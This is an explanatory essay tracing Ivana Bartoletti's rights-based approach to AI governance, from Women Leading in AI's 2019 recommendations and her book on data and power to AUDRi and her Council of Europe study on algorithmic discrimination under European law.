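# Ivana Bartoletti's rights-based approach to AI governance

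## Ethics codes, rights law and the first demands for regulation, 2018–2019

Ivana Bartoletti is a privacy specialist who argues that governments should control artificial intelligence through law, above all law that gives people enforceable rights. Her academic background is in human rights and law, and The Portobello Bookshop's *Ivana Bartoletti* lists earlier posts as adviser to a human rights minister and as an information governance manager in the counter-fraud service of Britain's NHS. In November 2019 she was head of privacy and data protection at the consultancy Gemserv, according to KuppingerCole's *Governance and Regulation* (2019). She published a book on AI and power in 2020. By December 2024, when Samaan (2024) interviewed her for UN News, she was global chief privacy and AI governance officer at Wipro, a multinational IT company, and so worked in the industry she wants governments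 to regulate.

Bartoletti made her first public demands through Women Leading in AI, a lobbying network. RegHorizon's *Ivana Bartoletti* dates its launch to May 2018. Allison Gardner, a data science lecturer at Keele University, was another co-founder, according to ForHumanity's *Allison Gardner*. The network took what is usually called a rights-based approach. It favoured governing AI through enforceable legal rights, with duties on states and companies, instead of the voluntary principles that most of the field was producing in 2018.

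### The quarrel over ethics codes

In April 2019, The Next Web's *Big tech's 'ethical guidelines' are no substitute for real regulation* (2019) noted that governments, corporations and think tanks had all published data ethics guides within a single year. By November, more than 100 ethics frameworks existed, all of them voluntary, according to Digital Watch's *Beyond ethics councils* (2019), a report of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. A typical code commits an organisation to be fair, transparent and accountable, but outsiders can do little if the organisation breaks that commitment. The world's data protection authorities have legal powers, but they too used the language of ethics. Their October 2018 declaration, summarised in the ICDPPC's *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), set out "guiding principles" on ethics that were meant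 to safeguard human rights.

Critics thought that framing AI governance as ethics was harmful. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that ethics had become the easy option for governments and companies that could not or would not regulate. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He also criticised the European Commission's plan to draft AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, and Wagner argued that recasting its contents as ethics turns rights into "potential" rights, which nobody can enforce in court and which the Commission might make binding only after enough public violations.

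Other writers reached similar conclusions. According to Techzine's *AI industry urgently needs to be regulated*, researchers at the AI Now institute, some of whom worked for Google and Microsoft, concluded that the industry had failed to regulate itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) argued that part of the problem was that suggestions for ethical guidelines often came from technology companies, while citizens and even governments had little involvement.

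This complaint is called ethics washing, meaning the use of ethics principles, boards or codes to appear responsible while avoiding binding rules or real change. Wagner credits the term to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, the same month Bartoletti's network began. Because the accusation is about motive, it is easy to make and hard to prove. Wagner's essay is a short provocation based on two examples, and it doesn't count how many codes delayed a law. The title of Bietti (2020), *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, names the opposite danger, which is rejecting moral philosophy because companies have abused the word "ethics". Wagner did not want to abandon ethics. He proposed minimum criteria for taking an ethical scheme seriously, including independent outside oversight, a ban on using ethics as a substitute for rights, and a clear statement of what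 happens when the scheme and the law conflict.

### What the law adds

When someone holds a legal right, someone else owes them a duty, a regulator or court decides whether that duty has been broken, and a remedy follows if it has. Three bodies of law matter most to Bartoletti's argument, and each defines these elements differently. The table shows the position in Britain around 2019.

| Body of law | The right | Who owes the duty | Who decides | What can follow |
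|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | Privacy, a fair hearing, and equal enjoyment of these and other rights | The state and public bodies | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights | A ruling that the state violated the right, sometimes with damages |
| Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Seeing and correcting one's data, and refusing some fully automated decisions | Any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | The Information Commissioner's Office, and the courts | Orders to change or stop the processing, fines, compensation |
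| Anti-discrimination law, chiefly the Equality Act 2010 | Equal treatment regardless of sex, race or another protected ground, including protection from neutral rules that hit one group harder without good reason | Employers, service providers and public bodies | Tribunals and courts | Compensation, and orders or recommendations to change a practice |

Human rights law, the GDPR and anti-discrimination law each have gaps. Human rights law binds states directly, but it reaches companies mostly through states' duty to take reasonable steps to make them respect rights. The GDPR applies to companies, but its best-known protection against automated decisions, Article 22, covers only those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by statute. If an official genuinely reviews the computer's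 advice before deciding, Article 22 does not apply. Anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a person reviews the decision, but a claimant has to notice that she has fared worse than other people, and someone turned down by a scoring system sees only her own result.

The law of 2018 already prohibited a lot, but people had few ways to find out when a system broke it. Most of the network's next proposals were meant to address that problem.

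### The ten recommendations

The network presented its recommendations at a packed event in Parliament. Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI* describes the event and the full list, which it dates to 2019, although RegHorizon's profile refers to a 2018 report. The document was collective, so its details may not all reflect Bartoletti's own preferences.

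Four of the ten proposals concern work and skills. The network wanted the law to compel companies to publish the effect of AI on their workforce and to retrain people whose jobs they automate. A company that could not redeploy those people would pay into a digital skills fund for them. A national skills audit would inform a training programme that particularly encouraged young women and other underrepresented groups to enter technology. The other six proposals concern control of the AI systems.

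The most ambitious recommendation is to approve AI systems the way medicines are approved. A drug company must test its product and satisfy a regulator before selling it, and monitoring for side effects continues afterwards. Jo Stevens, a British MP who spoke at the launch, made the same case before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in an exchange recorded by openparliament.ca. She said that nobody may put a medicine on the market without looking for unintended effects, and that women and ethnic minorities were already losing jobs, loans and mortgages because of AI. The comparison is attractive because the company would have to show that its product is safe enough, whereas at present an injured person has to show that it was not. But a medicine is a fixed substance with a stated use, while developers update software after release, and one model can sort both job applications and benefit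 claims. The recommendation as listed leaves open which systems would need approval and what would count as a successful trial of fairness.

The proposals also include a new regulatory function, which would work alongside the Information Commissioner's Office and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It would audit algorithms, investigate complaints from individuals, and issue notices and fines for breaches of the GDPR, equality law and human rights law. It would also make sure that users get a full explanation of an algorithm and that the public can scrutinise it. The fines would be a bigger change than they look because, although the Information Commissioner could already fine for data protection breaches, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces British equality law, has no power to fine anyone. A single authority responsible for both data protection and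 equality law could treat a biased system as one problem.

Participants disagreed that night about whether this needed a new institution. Sue Daley of the trade body techUK urged the audience to consider building the regulator out of an existing one, to avoid complexity and duplication. She had a point, since several British regulators can already audit automated systems during an investigation, and some have done so in cases that led to enforcement. In her later work for the Council of Europe, Bartoletti took up the harder question of what audits can and cannot detect.

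The network also wanted mandatory algorithmic impact assessments wherever an AI system has a significant effect on individuals. An impact assessment is a documented check, before and during use, of how a system may affect people and their rights. Data protection law already had a version for privacy. An algorithmic assessment checks for bias, which can enter through historical data or through a proxy, a seemingly neutral item such as a postcode that stands in for a protected characteristic. Bartoletti (2019) wrote in *AI in Healthcare*, a short conference paper, that a hospital needs both kinds of assessment, logs of who changed what, and purchasing rules under which it asks how a supplier trained its algorithm.

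How much an impact assessment achieves depends on what its answers require an organisation to do. The Canadian government's version, which an official describes in the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings algorithmic impact assessments APPG event*, has about 80 questions. The answers determine an impact level, which sets the department's obligations, such as testing, monitoring, and consultation with lawyers and outside experts. Without such obligations, an impact assessment is just paperwork, and a company could use it much as it uses an ethics code.

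Public-sector organisations using AI for certain purposes would also have to tell citizens that a machine made the decision, explain how the machine reached it, and say what would need to change for them to get a different outcome. The last requirement is the most useful. A description of how a statistical model works helps very few people, but a person can act on or contest an explanation such as "with one more year of address history the answer would have been yes".

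### A refused benefit claim

A hypothetical example shows how these parts would fit together. A woman asks her council for help with her rent. The council uses a commercial system that scores claims for fraud risk, and the system rejects her claim.

Under the network's scheme, the supplier would first have needed approval, based on evidence about unintended effects as well as accuracy. The council would have carried out an impact assessment, because losing rent support is a significant effect, and should have asked whether postcode stands in for ethnicity. In its refusal letter, the council would have told the claimant that a machine decided, that three addresses in two years pushed her score over the threshold, and that proof of a single stable tenancy would reverse the result. She would have seen that two of the addresses belonged to someone else with her name. The GDPR gives her the right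 to have the council correct that data error.

Suppose the council refuses and she complains to the regulator. The regulator audits the system and finds that claims from her district fail at twice the rate of similar claims elsewhere, and that most people in the district belong to one ethnic minority. Unless the council can justify the difference, this is algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified disadvantage to a protected group that arises from the design, data or use of an automated system. The regulator can issue a notice and a fine.

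The claimant still has no rent money, because fines go to the public purse and none of the ten recommendations creates a right to compensation or a fresh decision. To get either, she would need to appeal or bring a claim under existing law, using the explanation and the audit as evidence. That evidence is a considerable gain, since without it she would probably never have known about her neighbours. But the network's proposals did little to make existing law cheaper or quicker to use.

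### The Certificate of Fairness

The network proposed a Certificate of Fairness, a quality mark that companies such as the supplier of the council's system could display, with criteria "defined at industry level, similarly to food labelling regulations". The network separately recommended "reduced liability" for companies that obtained one, to encourage innovation and competitiveness.

This fits poorly with the rest of the package. At the launch, Stevens said that time had run out for big technology companies to regulate themselves, and Roger Taylor of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation pointed out that the people most affected by algorithms have the least power to decide what is fair. If industry sets the criteria for a certificate, companies make that decision and then get reduced liability for meeting their own criteria. In the example, the mark that reassured the council could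 weaken the claimant's case against the supplier. Food labelling is also a strange model for this, since legislators write most of its rules and manufacturers can't choose their own definition of an allergen.

On a more charitable reading, "at industry level" may mean sector by sector, with different criteria for banks and hospitals, and the new regulator might have kept a veto. Reduced liability could have meant smaller fines without affecting compensation. The recommendation is unclear on these points, and whether the certificate is a form of self-regulation depends on both.

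Later official thinking in Britain gives the idea mixed support. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrote in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that standards for AI were still unfinished in July 2023, and that voluntary certification might for the time being be too undeveloped to establish trust. The unit noted that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where safety concerns drove top-down rules, but it saw a possible longer-term role for voluntary schemes on matters such as fairness. That would suit a certificate added to binding rules, but it is a poor argument for letting the certificate reduce a company's obligations under them.

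### Bartoletti on voluntary ethics

Bartoletti's writing from these two years is less uniform than the network's list. In the healthcare paper she called for clear codes of privacy and ethics, and cautiously added that it was "perhaps necessary" for someone to enforce those codes and for regulators to audit the algorithms. At this point she wanted ethics codes enforced and did not yet oppose them.

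Bartoletti sounds more impatient in *Intelligent futures*, a blog post for the Fabian Society, a left-wing British think tank that she chaired. She praised the Google employees who had protested in 2019 against the membership of the company's new ethics board, and asked whether workers should have seats on a "(proper) ethics board", implying criticism of Google's. She added that talk of ethics and fair algorithms should not overshadow the question of what AI is for and whether workers and citizens gain anything from it.

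Bartoletti made the case for regulation most plainly in July 2019, when she wrote in *We Need A Moon-Landing Scale Response To Solve Tech's Crisis Of Legitimacy* that "relying on voluntary 'ethics' without strong regulation is a risk we cannot take". She welcomed the promise of AI legislation from Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and argued that the people now running the digital industry could not be the ones to define what is human and ethical. In press coverage of the network's report, reproduced in 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms*, she asks politicians to "get a grip and set the rules".

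The phrase "ethics washing" does not appear in these texts, but Bartoletti expressed a milder form of the concern behind it. She objected to leaving ethics voluntary and in the hands of company bosses, without accusing particular companies of bad faith. Her view may have hardened in the few months between "perhaps necessary" and "a risk we cannot take", or the change in wording may equally reflect the difference between a medical computing conference and a newspaper's opinion page.

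### Can rights do the work of ethics?

In July 2019, the philosopher Canca (2019) objected in *AI & Global Governance* to dropping voluntary ethics as too weak and relying on human rights alone. She was answering a Harvard report on AI and human rights, and doesn't mention Bartoletti.

Canca accepts that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, has wide support. But she says the same is true of ethics at a general level, since nobody opposes health or justice. People disagree when two values conflict. Her example is AI for medical diagnosis, which serves the right to life but needs patients' data and so limits the right to privacy. If engineers can protect privacy completely, the system is acceptable under every framework. If they can't, and patients are dying in the meantime, the Declaration provides no way to choose between the two rights. National laws do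 settle such conflicts, but each adds its own interpretation, so rights lose the universality that made them attractive. Ethical theories at least contain principles for the trade-off. A utilitarian would seek the least overall harm, a Kantian would ask what consent and respect for persons require, and a theorist of justice would look at who gains and who loses.

Bartoletti had noted the same conflict in her healthcare paper, where she wrote that privacy law requires organisations to collect as little data as possible, while big data means collecting all of it. She called the two hard to reconcile.

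The best reply comes from Kate Jones, in a 2023 paper for Chatham House, the London international affairs institute. Jones does not discuss Bartoletti either. She argues that rights law has dealt with conflicts of this kind for decades and has a procedure for them. A court first asks whether a measure interferes with a right. If so, it asks whether the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. For Canca's diagnostic tool, better medicine is clearly a legitimate aim. The argument would be about whether fewer records, or records without names, would be enough, and then about whether the remaining intrusion is proportionate to the benefit. The data sharing in the DeepMind case that Wagner described would fail at an earlier step because it had no legal basis, however great the medical benefit.

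Jones's reply refutes the claim that rights give no guidance in a conflict. Even the Universal Declaration, in Article 29, allows laws to limit rights in order to protect the rights of others or the general welfare. But part of Canca's objection still holds, because proportionality can't be measured. A judge who decides that earlier cancer diagnosis justifies a given amount of intrusion and no more is making a moral judgement, and could make it badly. The law's contribution is that the judge must give reasons, a higher court can overturn the decision, and the loser has to comply.

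Jones calls rights necessary but insufficient for governing AI, a baseline to which others can add ethical principles. Bartoletti held a similar position in 2019. She wanted ethics codes to be enforced and workers to sit on ethics boards. Canca's argument against replacing ethics with rights doesn't undermine either demand.

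## Data, technology companies and power, 2020–2022

In 2018 and 2019 Bartoletti mostly asked who should make companies behave well, but in *An Artificial Revolution*, published in May 2020, she asked why companies had so much power over other people's lives in the first place. In the introduction she concludes that technical solutions will not deal with the problems of AI and big data, and that "only politics will". The book is short and written for general readers. Bartoletti told Dawn Walter, who interviewed her just before publication, that she wanted something people could discuss at the kitchen table.

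### From data to power

Bartoletti's argument begins with the claim that people create data. She put this most clearly in a December 2022 talk, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *A global framework to AI transparency* (2022), where she said that data is not like mushrooms in the forest, because we create it rather than find it. She also told Walter she was tired of hearing data called the new oil. Oil was in the ground before anyone drilled for it, but a record of what someone read last night exists only because somebody built a system to make it, and they could have recorded something else or nothing.

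A bank might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its staff could choose to record loans and credit cards in the applicant's own name but leave out rent and household bills. They would also choose the label the model learns to predict, such as "never missed a payment in five years". Another bank could reasonably make different choices on both points.

Suppose many married women in the area have run their households on accounts in their husbands' names. Their own credit records are accurate but contain few entries. In the model's training data, people with short credit histories default more often, so the model gives these women low scores. Bartoletti said in the talk that decisions made with such data "perpetuate and crystallize society". She dislikes the word "bias", which she calls a soft term, because it makes the problem sound like a technical fault that engineers could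 repair. In her view, no technical solution can fix centuries of structural inequality.

The bank then uses the scores to allocate loans. Bartoletti distinguishes allocating from editing, in which an algorithm groups people by their browsing history and other traces and chooses which news or products each group sees. The two can combine, so that a woman with a low score might be refused one loan and never see the advertisement for a cheaper one.

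Bartoletti calls data a form of capital because it accumulates, and those who have a lot of it are well placed to get more. The bank, for example, has the records, the model and the list of everyone it turned down, and it gains more data with each new customer, while the applicant has only a letter. Bartoletti was still making this point in April 2026, when she told Patete (2026), in *Artificial intelligence?*, that whoever decides a system's data, goals and rules also decides who is "seen, evaluated, and rewarded".

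Bartoletti argued that large technology companies have a further advantage because they set the terms of public discussion, with their PR departments supplying the good news about AI and whistle-blowers the bad. She told Walter that people who expose these problems often suffer for it. She cited the Google employees who walked out and the Amazon workers who left their offices on 1 May as staff who had shown what lay behind Silicon Valley's image.

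The word "violence" is the weakest part of this argument. Bartoletti writes that collecting data is an act of choice and also "of violence", yet in the interview she praised Caroline Criado-Perez, whose book *Invisible Women* is largely about the harm done to women because researchers collected too little data about them. If collection as such were violence, it would be odd to ask for more of it. Bartoletti's position in the 2022 talk is easier to defend. She held that some experiences are better left unrecorded, that some data is worth sharing because it improves many lives, and that the people concerned, especially the most vulnerable, should help decide what to record and share.

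Inequality in the data also doesn't have to produce unequal scores. The bank could start counting rent payments, which would immediately give many of those women a decent record. Bartoletti accepts this, and told Walter that a fair outcome requires a "socially conscious choice". Her main complaint is about who gets to make that choice. A bank that already profits from its scores has little reason to change them.

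### Low-paid labellers and female voices

In one of the book's examples, some medical systems learn to spot cancerous polyps (growths in the bowel) from images in which people have marked the polyps by hand. The work is low-paid, and the hospital that buys the system sees only software that appears to have learned without human help. The labellers' judgement goes into the product, but they don't own the product and have no say in its use.

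Discrimination law does little for these workers unless their employer pays them less because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. They need labour law and unions, so the example fits poorly with an approach centred on privacy and equality. Frances O'Grady, then general secretary of Britain's Trades Union Congress, addressed labour in her endorsement of the book, writing that AI could improve life only if workers and unions were part of the conversation.

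The book's other example is voice assistants with female voices. Companies choose these voices, so nobody can blame an unequal dataset. Feminists object that a machine that sounds like a woman and exists to take orders repeats the old idea that women are there to serve. It is hard to see what legal claim would follow, since no individual has lost a job or a loan. Public criticism may sometimes be enough to bring change. In 2021 Apple stopped giving American users a female Siri voice by default, although no law required it to.

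### The claim about right-wing populism

The third chapter links algorithms to right-wing populism, a style of politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and often against immigrants or minorities. The publisher calls the relationship "symbiotic", meaning that each strengthens the other. The blurb for Intelligence Squared's podcast *An Artificial Revolution, with Ivana Bartoletti and Yassmin Abdel-Magied* (2020) kept that adjective but replaced populism with the much broader "social media anger".

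Bartoletti herself describes two ways in which technology affects politics. In the introduction she writes that algorithms increasingly drive political opinions, and that people lose their sense of community as each of them receives different news. To Walter she predicted that automation would cause mass unemployment and that the resulting discontent would make polarised politics worse. The introduction bases the claim about news on what she has seen as a privacy professional. Her observations are a good reason to investigate, but they can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of austerity, migration or anything else that helped populists in the 2010s.

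Neither mechanism explains why the right should gain more than the left. Unemployed people with personalised news feeds could just as well vote for left-wing populists, and *Algorithm-driven populism* (2021), an article on how algorithms shape populist discourse, notes that people call leaders on both sides populist. cep's *Threat of digital populism to European democracy* (2023), a think-tank study of Germany, Italy and France, found that most of the actors using digital media in this way were right-wing, but the right may simply have been better at it.

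Better evidence came from an experiment inside Twitter, reported in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) by Huszár, Ktena, O'Brien and colleagues. The company had randomly assigned a control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, to a timeline in reverse chronological order. Everyone else could get an algorithmically personalised timeline. The researchers measured how much further politicians' tweets reached among people with the personalised version. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They found no evidence that it amplified far-right or far-left groups more than moderate ones.

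The finding supports Bartoletti's general point that a ranking system is not politically neutral, but weakens the specific link to right-wing populism, since many of the parties she was worried about are on the far right. The study covered one platform in 2020 and measured what people could see, not how they voted, so it does not show whether personalised feeds change anyone's politics.

### Why Bartoletti turns to law and politics

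Even if every technology company adopted excellent principles and kept to them, Bartoletti would still have an objection. The book's example of Britain's National Health Service shows why. The government had encouraged patients to put health questions to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to take pressure off family doctors. Amazon could make that service accurate, private and equally good with every accent, and the health service would still be short of money. Bartoletti agreed with Walter that technology could not replace funding. Whether to pay for more doctors is a decision for voters and governments, and a company's code of conduct does not help them make it.

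She reasons the same way about women in technology. Her network's recommendations had included training to bring more young women into the field, and she still thought that necessary. But she told Walter that she got angry when she heard that more women in coding would produce better technology, because women are mostly missing from the top of businesses and countries, where people decide what technology is for.

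Bartoletti was fairly moderate on the law. She said that privacy, human rights and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI but might not cover all the harm that automated decisions could do, so the first priority was a "fitness test" of existing laws. She also favoured new regulation, partly because other countries would have to adapt to it, as they had with the GDPR. She rejected the idea that individuals should protect themselves by reading privacy notices, which most people click through. She saw privacy as a collective good, and so thought that engineers should build it into products and regulators should enforce the law.

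These proposals are milder than one would expect if data is capital. The obvious remedies would then be those proposed for other concentrations of capital, such as breaking up companies, taxing them or putting some of the asset in public hands. Data protection law mainly governs how an organisation uses data. The loan applicant can ask for a copy of her file and correct it, but the bank still has as much data as before. A defender of Bartoletti could answer that limits on use make data less valuable to own, which is true where regulators enforce them. But a company can comply with every rule on privacy and discrimination and still dominate its market.

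Bartoletti also wanted international oversight. In the introduction she asks why there is no movement against AI like the one against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and warns that without controls and international law AI will be just as dangerous, perhaps more so. The comparison works well enough as a model for public pressure but is less useful for inspection, because inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, while a scoring model is a file that any holder can copy.

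The nuclear comparison also doesn't quite fit the rest of the book, which is about present harm. The American publisher's description contrasts film's killer machines, HAL 9000 and the Terminator, with a "dystopian present" that AI is already creating. That is marketing copy, but the book's examples support it. Badly paid labellers, Alexa standing in for a doctor and personalised news were all real in 2020, and none of them requires a machine with its own intentions.

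### AUDRi and universal digital rights

In 2022, Women Leading in AI and Equality Now, which uses the law to fight violence and discrimination against women and girls, formed the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) to campaign for international oversight. According to AUDRi's *About The Alliance for Universal Digital Rights*, Equality Now had campaigned against online sexual exploitation since 2018 and had concluded that women could do very little to keep themselves safe unless governments around the world acted. Bartoletti joined AUDRi's steering group, and Emma Gibson, chief executive of Women Leading in AI, led the campaign. The founders consulted Amnesty International, the Mozilla Foundation and several governments, among others, so AUDRi's demands are not Bartoletti's alone.

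AUDRi published nine principles in November 2022. They cover equality, safety and privacy, self-determination, internet access, free expression, secure networks, language, binding standards and democratic governance. The full text, *A digital framework for a future where everyone in the digital world*, briefly makes the book's argument that historical data is not neutral, that it reflects society's inequalities, and that using it uncritically perpetuates them.

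AUDRi adds a reason to go beyond national law. The digital environment, like the natural environment, crosses borders, so separate national laws cannot protect everyone in it. The British regulator that the network had proposed earlier could have fined a British lender, but it could have done little for a woman in Kenya whose abuser used an American platform. AUDRi therefore asks governments for "mutual and binding agreements". National law would still be important. At AUDRi's launch session, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Guaranteeing Universal Digital Rights for All* (2022), a speaker for the coalition said that countries would base their own laws and policies on the common standards.

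The most important proposal for people whom an algorithm has turned down is a "presumption of algorithmic bias", which Bartoletti argued for in her 2022 talk. Someone may lose out because she visited a website that acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and she has no way to discover the pattern. Bartoletti argued that in some cases whoever produced the system should have to show that it is fair. A loan applicant would then no longer need evidence that only the bank has. AUDRi, however, says only that such a presumption "should be considered".

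The principles are firmer about companies. AUDRi objects that industry standards and voluntary codes driven by the private sector still largely govern the internet, without formal government oversight. It wants states to compel technology companies to base content moderation on human rights. It also wants open standards with complete interoperability, so that people on competing services can communicate. The interoperability demand comes closest to addressing the book's point about capital, because a user could leave a dominant platform without losing her contacts.

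Bartoletti also revived the idea of a quality mark, improving on the network's Certificate of Fairness. It appears in the Internet Governance Forum's summary of her talk as a global "kitemark" for systems that have passed a fairness audit. Instead of industry-level criteria, she now spoke of authorities that would repeatedly check a system against human rights, privacy and consumer law. She said people should trust those authorities rather than the technology.

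The wording of AUDRi's principle on free expression could backfire. It protects the exchange of "non-harmful and non-exploitative information", and a government that wants to silence critics can call their information harmful. AUDRi adds that any restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, but those tests help only where courts are independent.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Rafael Pérez Galindo, who spoke for the Spanish government at the launch session, said that Spain's charter of digital rights had not tried to discover new rights, and that the question was how to enforce the ones people already had. AUDRi calls for universal mechanisms to hold violators to account but doesn't name a court or agency that would do so. According to its submission, AUDRi later joined UN Women and other organisations in asking the UN to base its Global Digital Compact,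 an agreement on digital cooperation, on universal standards and human rights. UN member states adopted the Compact in September 2024 as a political commitment that is not legally binding.

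## The legal argument in the Council of Europe study, 2022–2023

In 2020 Bartoletti called for a "fitness test" of existing laws, and in 2022 she helped carry one out for discrimination law. The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), commissioned her and Raphaële Xenidis, a scholar of European equality law, to study AI and equality. Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023), in *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, found that European law already covers many cases of algorithmic discrimination, but that victims struggle to use it and that it does not protect some of them.

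The study's opinions are those of Bartoletti and Xenidis and do not necessarily reflect the Council of Europe's official policy. They did not say who wrote which part, but the legal chapters rely heavily on Xenidis's earlier research, and the passages on voice assistants and online hate cite Bartoletti's book. *Preliminary draft Council of Europe study on the impact of artificial intelligence* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2022) already contained most of the legal argument by 21 October 2022, although the pages for recommendations were still blank. It also included the presumption of algorithmic bias that Bartoletti defended in her talk that December.

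### What makes algorithmic discrimination different

The Dutch tax authorities used an automated system to look for fraud among parents who claimed childcare benefits. It treated dual nationality as a high risk factor. According to Bartoletti and Xenidis, the system flagged more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters. The authorities suspended the benefits of families with an immigrant background and told some of them to repay what they had received. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

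Software applies a prejudice to every family's file, while a prejudiced official can mistreat only the families whose files reach her desk. The parents had little chance to challenge the result because nobody explained it to them. The fault was partly human, as a parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and officials who had hidden information or misled parliament. The scandal is therefore good evidence that software makes a bad rule easier to hide, but weak evidence that machines discriminate on their own.

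Amazon's recruitment tool shows how proxies work. The company trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked women down. Neutralising words such as "women" did not help, because the system could infer a candidate's sex from other data, and Amazon had to drop it. Keeping the tool would have created what Bartoletti and Xenidis call a feedback loop, in which the tool recommends mostly men, their CVs join the training data, and the next version learns from even more examples of successful male candidates.

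It can also be unclear who is responsible. In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked Facebook to show job advertisements without targeting any particular audience. Facebook showed one for a truck driver to an audience that was 93% male, and one for an educator to an audience that was 96% female. Probably no engineer had written a rule to divide the audiences by gender either. Bartoletti and Xenidis conclude that both the provider that builds a system and the organisation that uses it may be to blame, and that finding a single cause is nearly impossible.

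### The limits of debiasing and audits

Companies have responded with ethics principles, audits and debiasing (technical changes to data or models meant to reduce unequal results between groups). Bartoletti and Xenidis count these as good practice. They also see some merit in a crude fix to OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, which appeared to add words like "black" or "female" to requests for a picture of a CEO. More varied pictures may weaken stereotypes over time, although they do not change who runs companies.

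Their main objection to debiasing is that it addresses only a system's inputs and outputs, not how people interpret the outputs. They cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw similar algorithmic risk scores treated white defendants more leniently than black ones, a disparity that perfectly balanced scores would not have prevented.

Engineers also have to decide what "fair" means, and the definitions conflict. Bartoletti and Xenidis give the example of a minority whose members lose their jobs more often because of racism, and so have more trouble repaying loans. To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants ask a bank for loans. 80 of the majority applicants and 60 of the minority applicants would repay, and the bank can predict exactly which ones.

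If the bank lends to exactly those applicants who would repay, it makes no mistakes but approves 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority. If it instead equalises approval rates by lending to 70 of every 100 applicants in each group, it turns away ten majority applicants who would have repaid and lends to ten minority applicants who will default. Those ten defaulters end up with worse credit ratings, and the minority looks even riskier to the next lender. Bartoletti and Xenidis see this danger in simply equalising outputs. Both lending rules are fair by one definition or another, but neither protects borrowers from losing their jobs.

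More data would not solve this either. Bartoletti and Xenidis borrow the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's distinction between injustices that make data inaccurate and injustices that the data records accurately. A bank can correct a misleadingly short credit history by counting rent payments. In the invented example, the histories are correct, and the injustice happened at work. The bank could offer payment breaks to borrowers who lose their jobs, but someone would have to decide to pay for them.

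An audit could at least reveal the gap between 80 and 60, but the auditor would need to know which applicants belong to the minority, and many European countries restrict the collection of such data. Lawyers are also unsure whether the GDPR lets organisations process sensitive data to look for bias. Without a common standard, two auditors could use different definitions and reach opposite verdicts on the same bank. Bartoletti and Xenidis would entrust access to sensitive data to organisations such as equality bodies and labour inspectorates, because they do not want big technology companies to collect more of it to look for bias.

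The data problem may be less severe than it looked in 2023. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) presents a method for finding possible indirect discrimination when nobody has recorded people's demographic group. The audited system, which checked students, disproportionately disadvantaged those with a non-European migration background. The method can show where to look, but someone still has to establish who is affected and whether the difference is justified.

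### Gaps in human rights and data protection law

Article 14 of the ECHR bans discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and religion, and on the open-ended ground of "other status". But it applies only alongside another Convention right. The Convention contains no right to a loan, so someone refused one by a biased system would first have to connect the refusal to a right such as respect for private life. Protocol No. 12 removes this condition, but in 2023 only 20 of the 46 member states had ratified it. Bartoletti and Xenidis built on Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 report, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, which says that the Convention does not directly regulate discrimination by private companies.

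Proxies are also a problem for Article 14. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is worse off because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disproportionately disadvantages one group. Most lawyers put algorithms in the indirect category, because developers rarely enter race or sex as an input. Bartoletti and Xenidis question whether a criterion is neutral if it reliably reveals someone's ethnicity, and suggest that a system which consistently disadvantages a whole group might be discriminating directly. The distinction matters less under the ECHR than under EU law, because the ECHR allows either kind to be justified if the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate.

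Some people lose out without belonging to any recognised group. An online shop might find that users of a certain web browser pay less attention to prices, and charge them more. They may be covered by the words "other status", because the Court has already protected people on the basis of their profession or place of residence. But it's hard to present the users of a browser as a group that needs protection, even if many companies treat them worse for years. Bartoletti and Xenidis leave open which injustices discrimination law should cover. That seems right, since charging inattentive shoppers more may be objectionable without being much like racism.

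Proof is the biggest obstacle in practice. A claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the other side has to justify itself. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) describes the same problem for consumers, who can rely on statistics in court but have great difficulty getting them.

A Finnish case in the study shows how much an investigator can help. A lender refused a man's online application, and Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated. The lender had used statistics on age, gender, language and place of residence and ignored the man's own credit history. Being male, Finnish-speaking and rural had all counted against him. A tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds.

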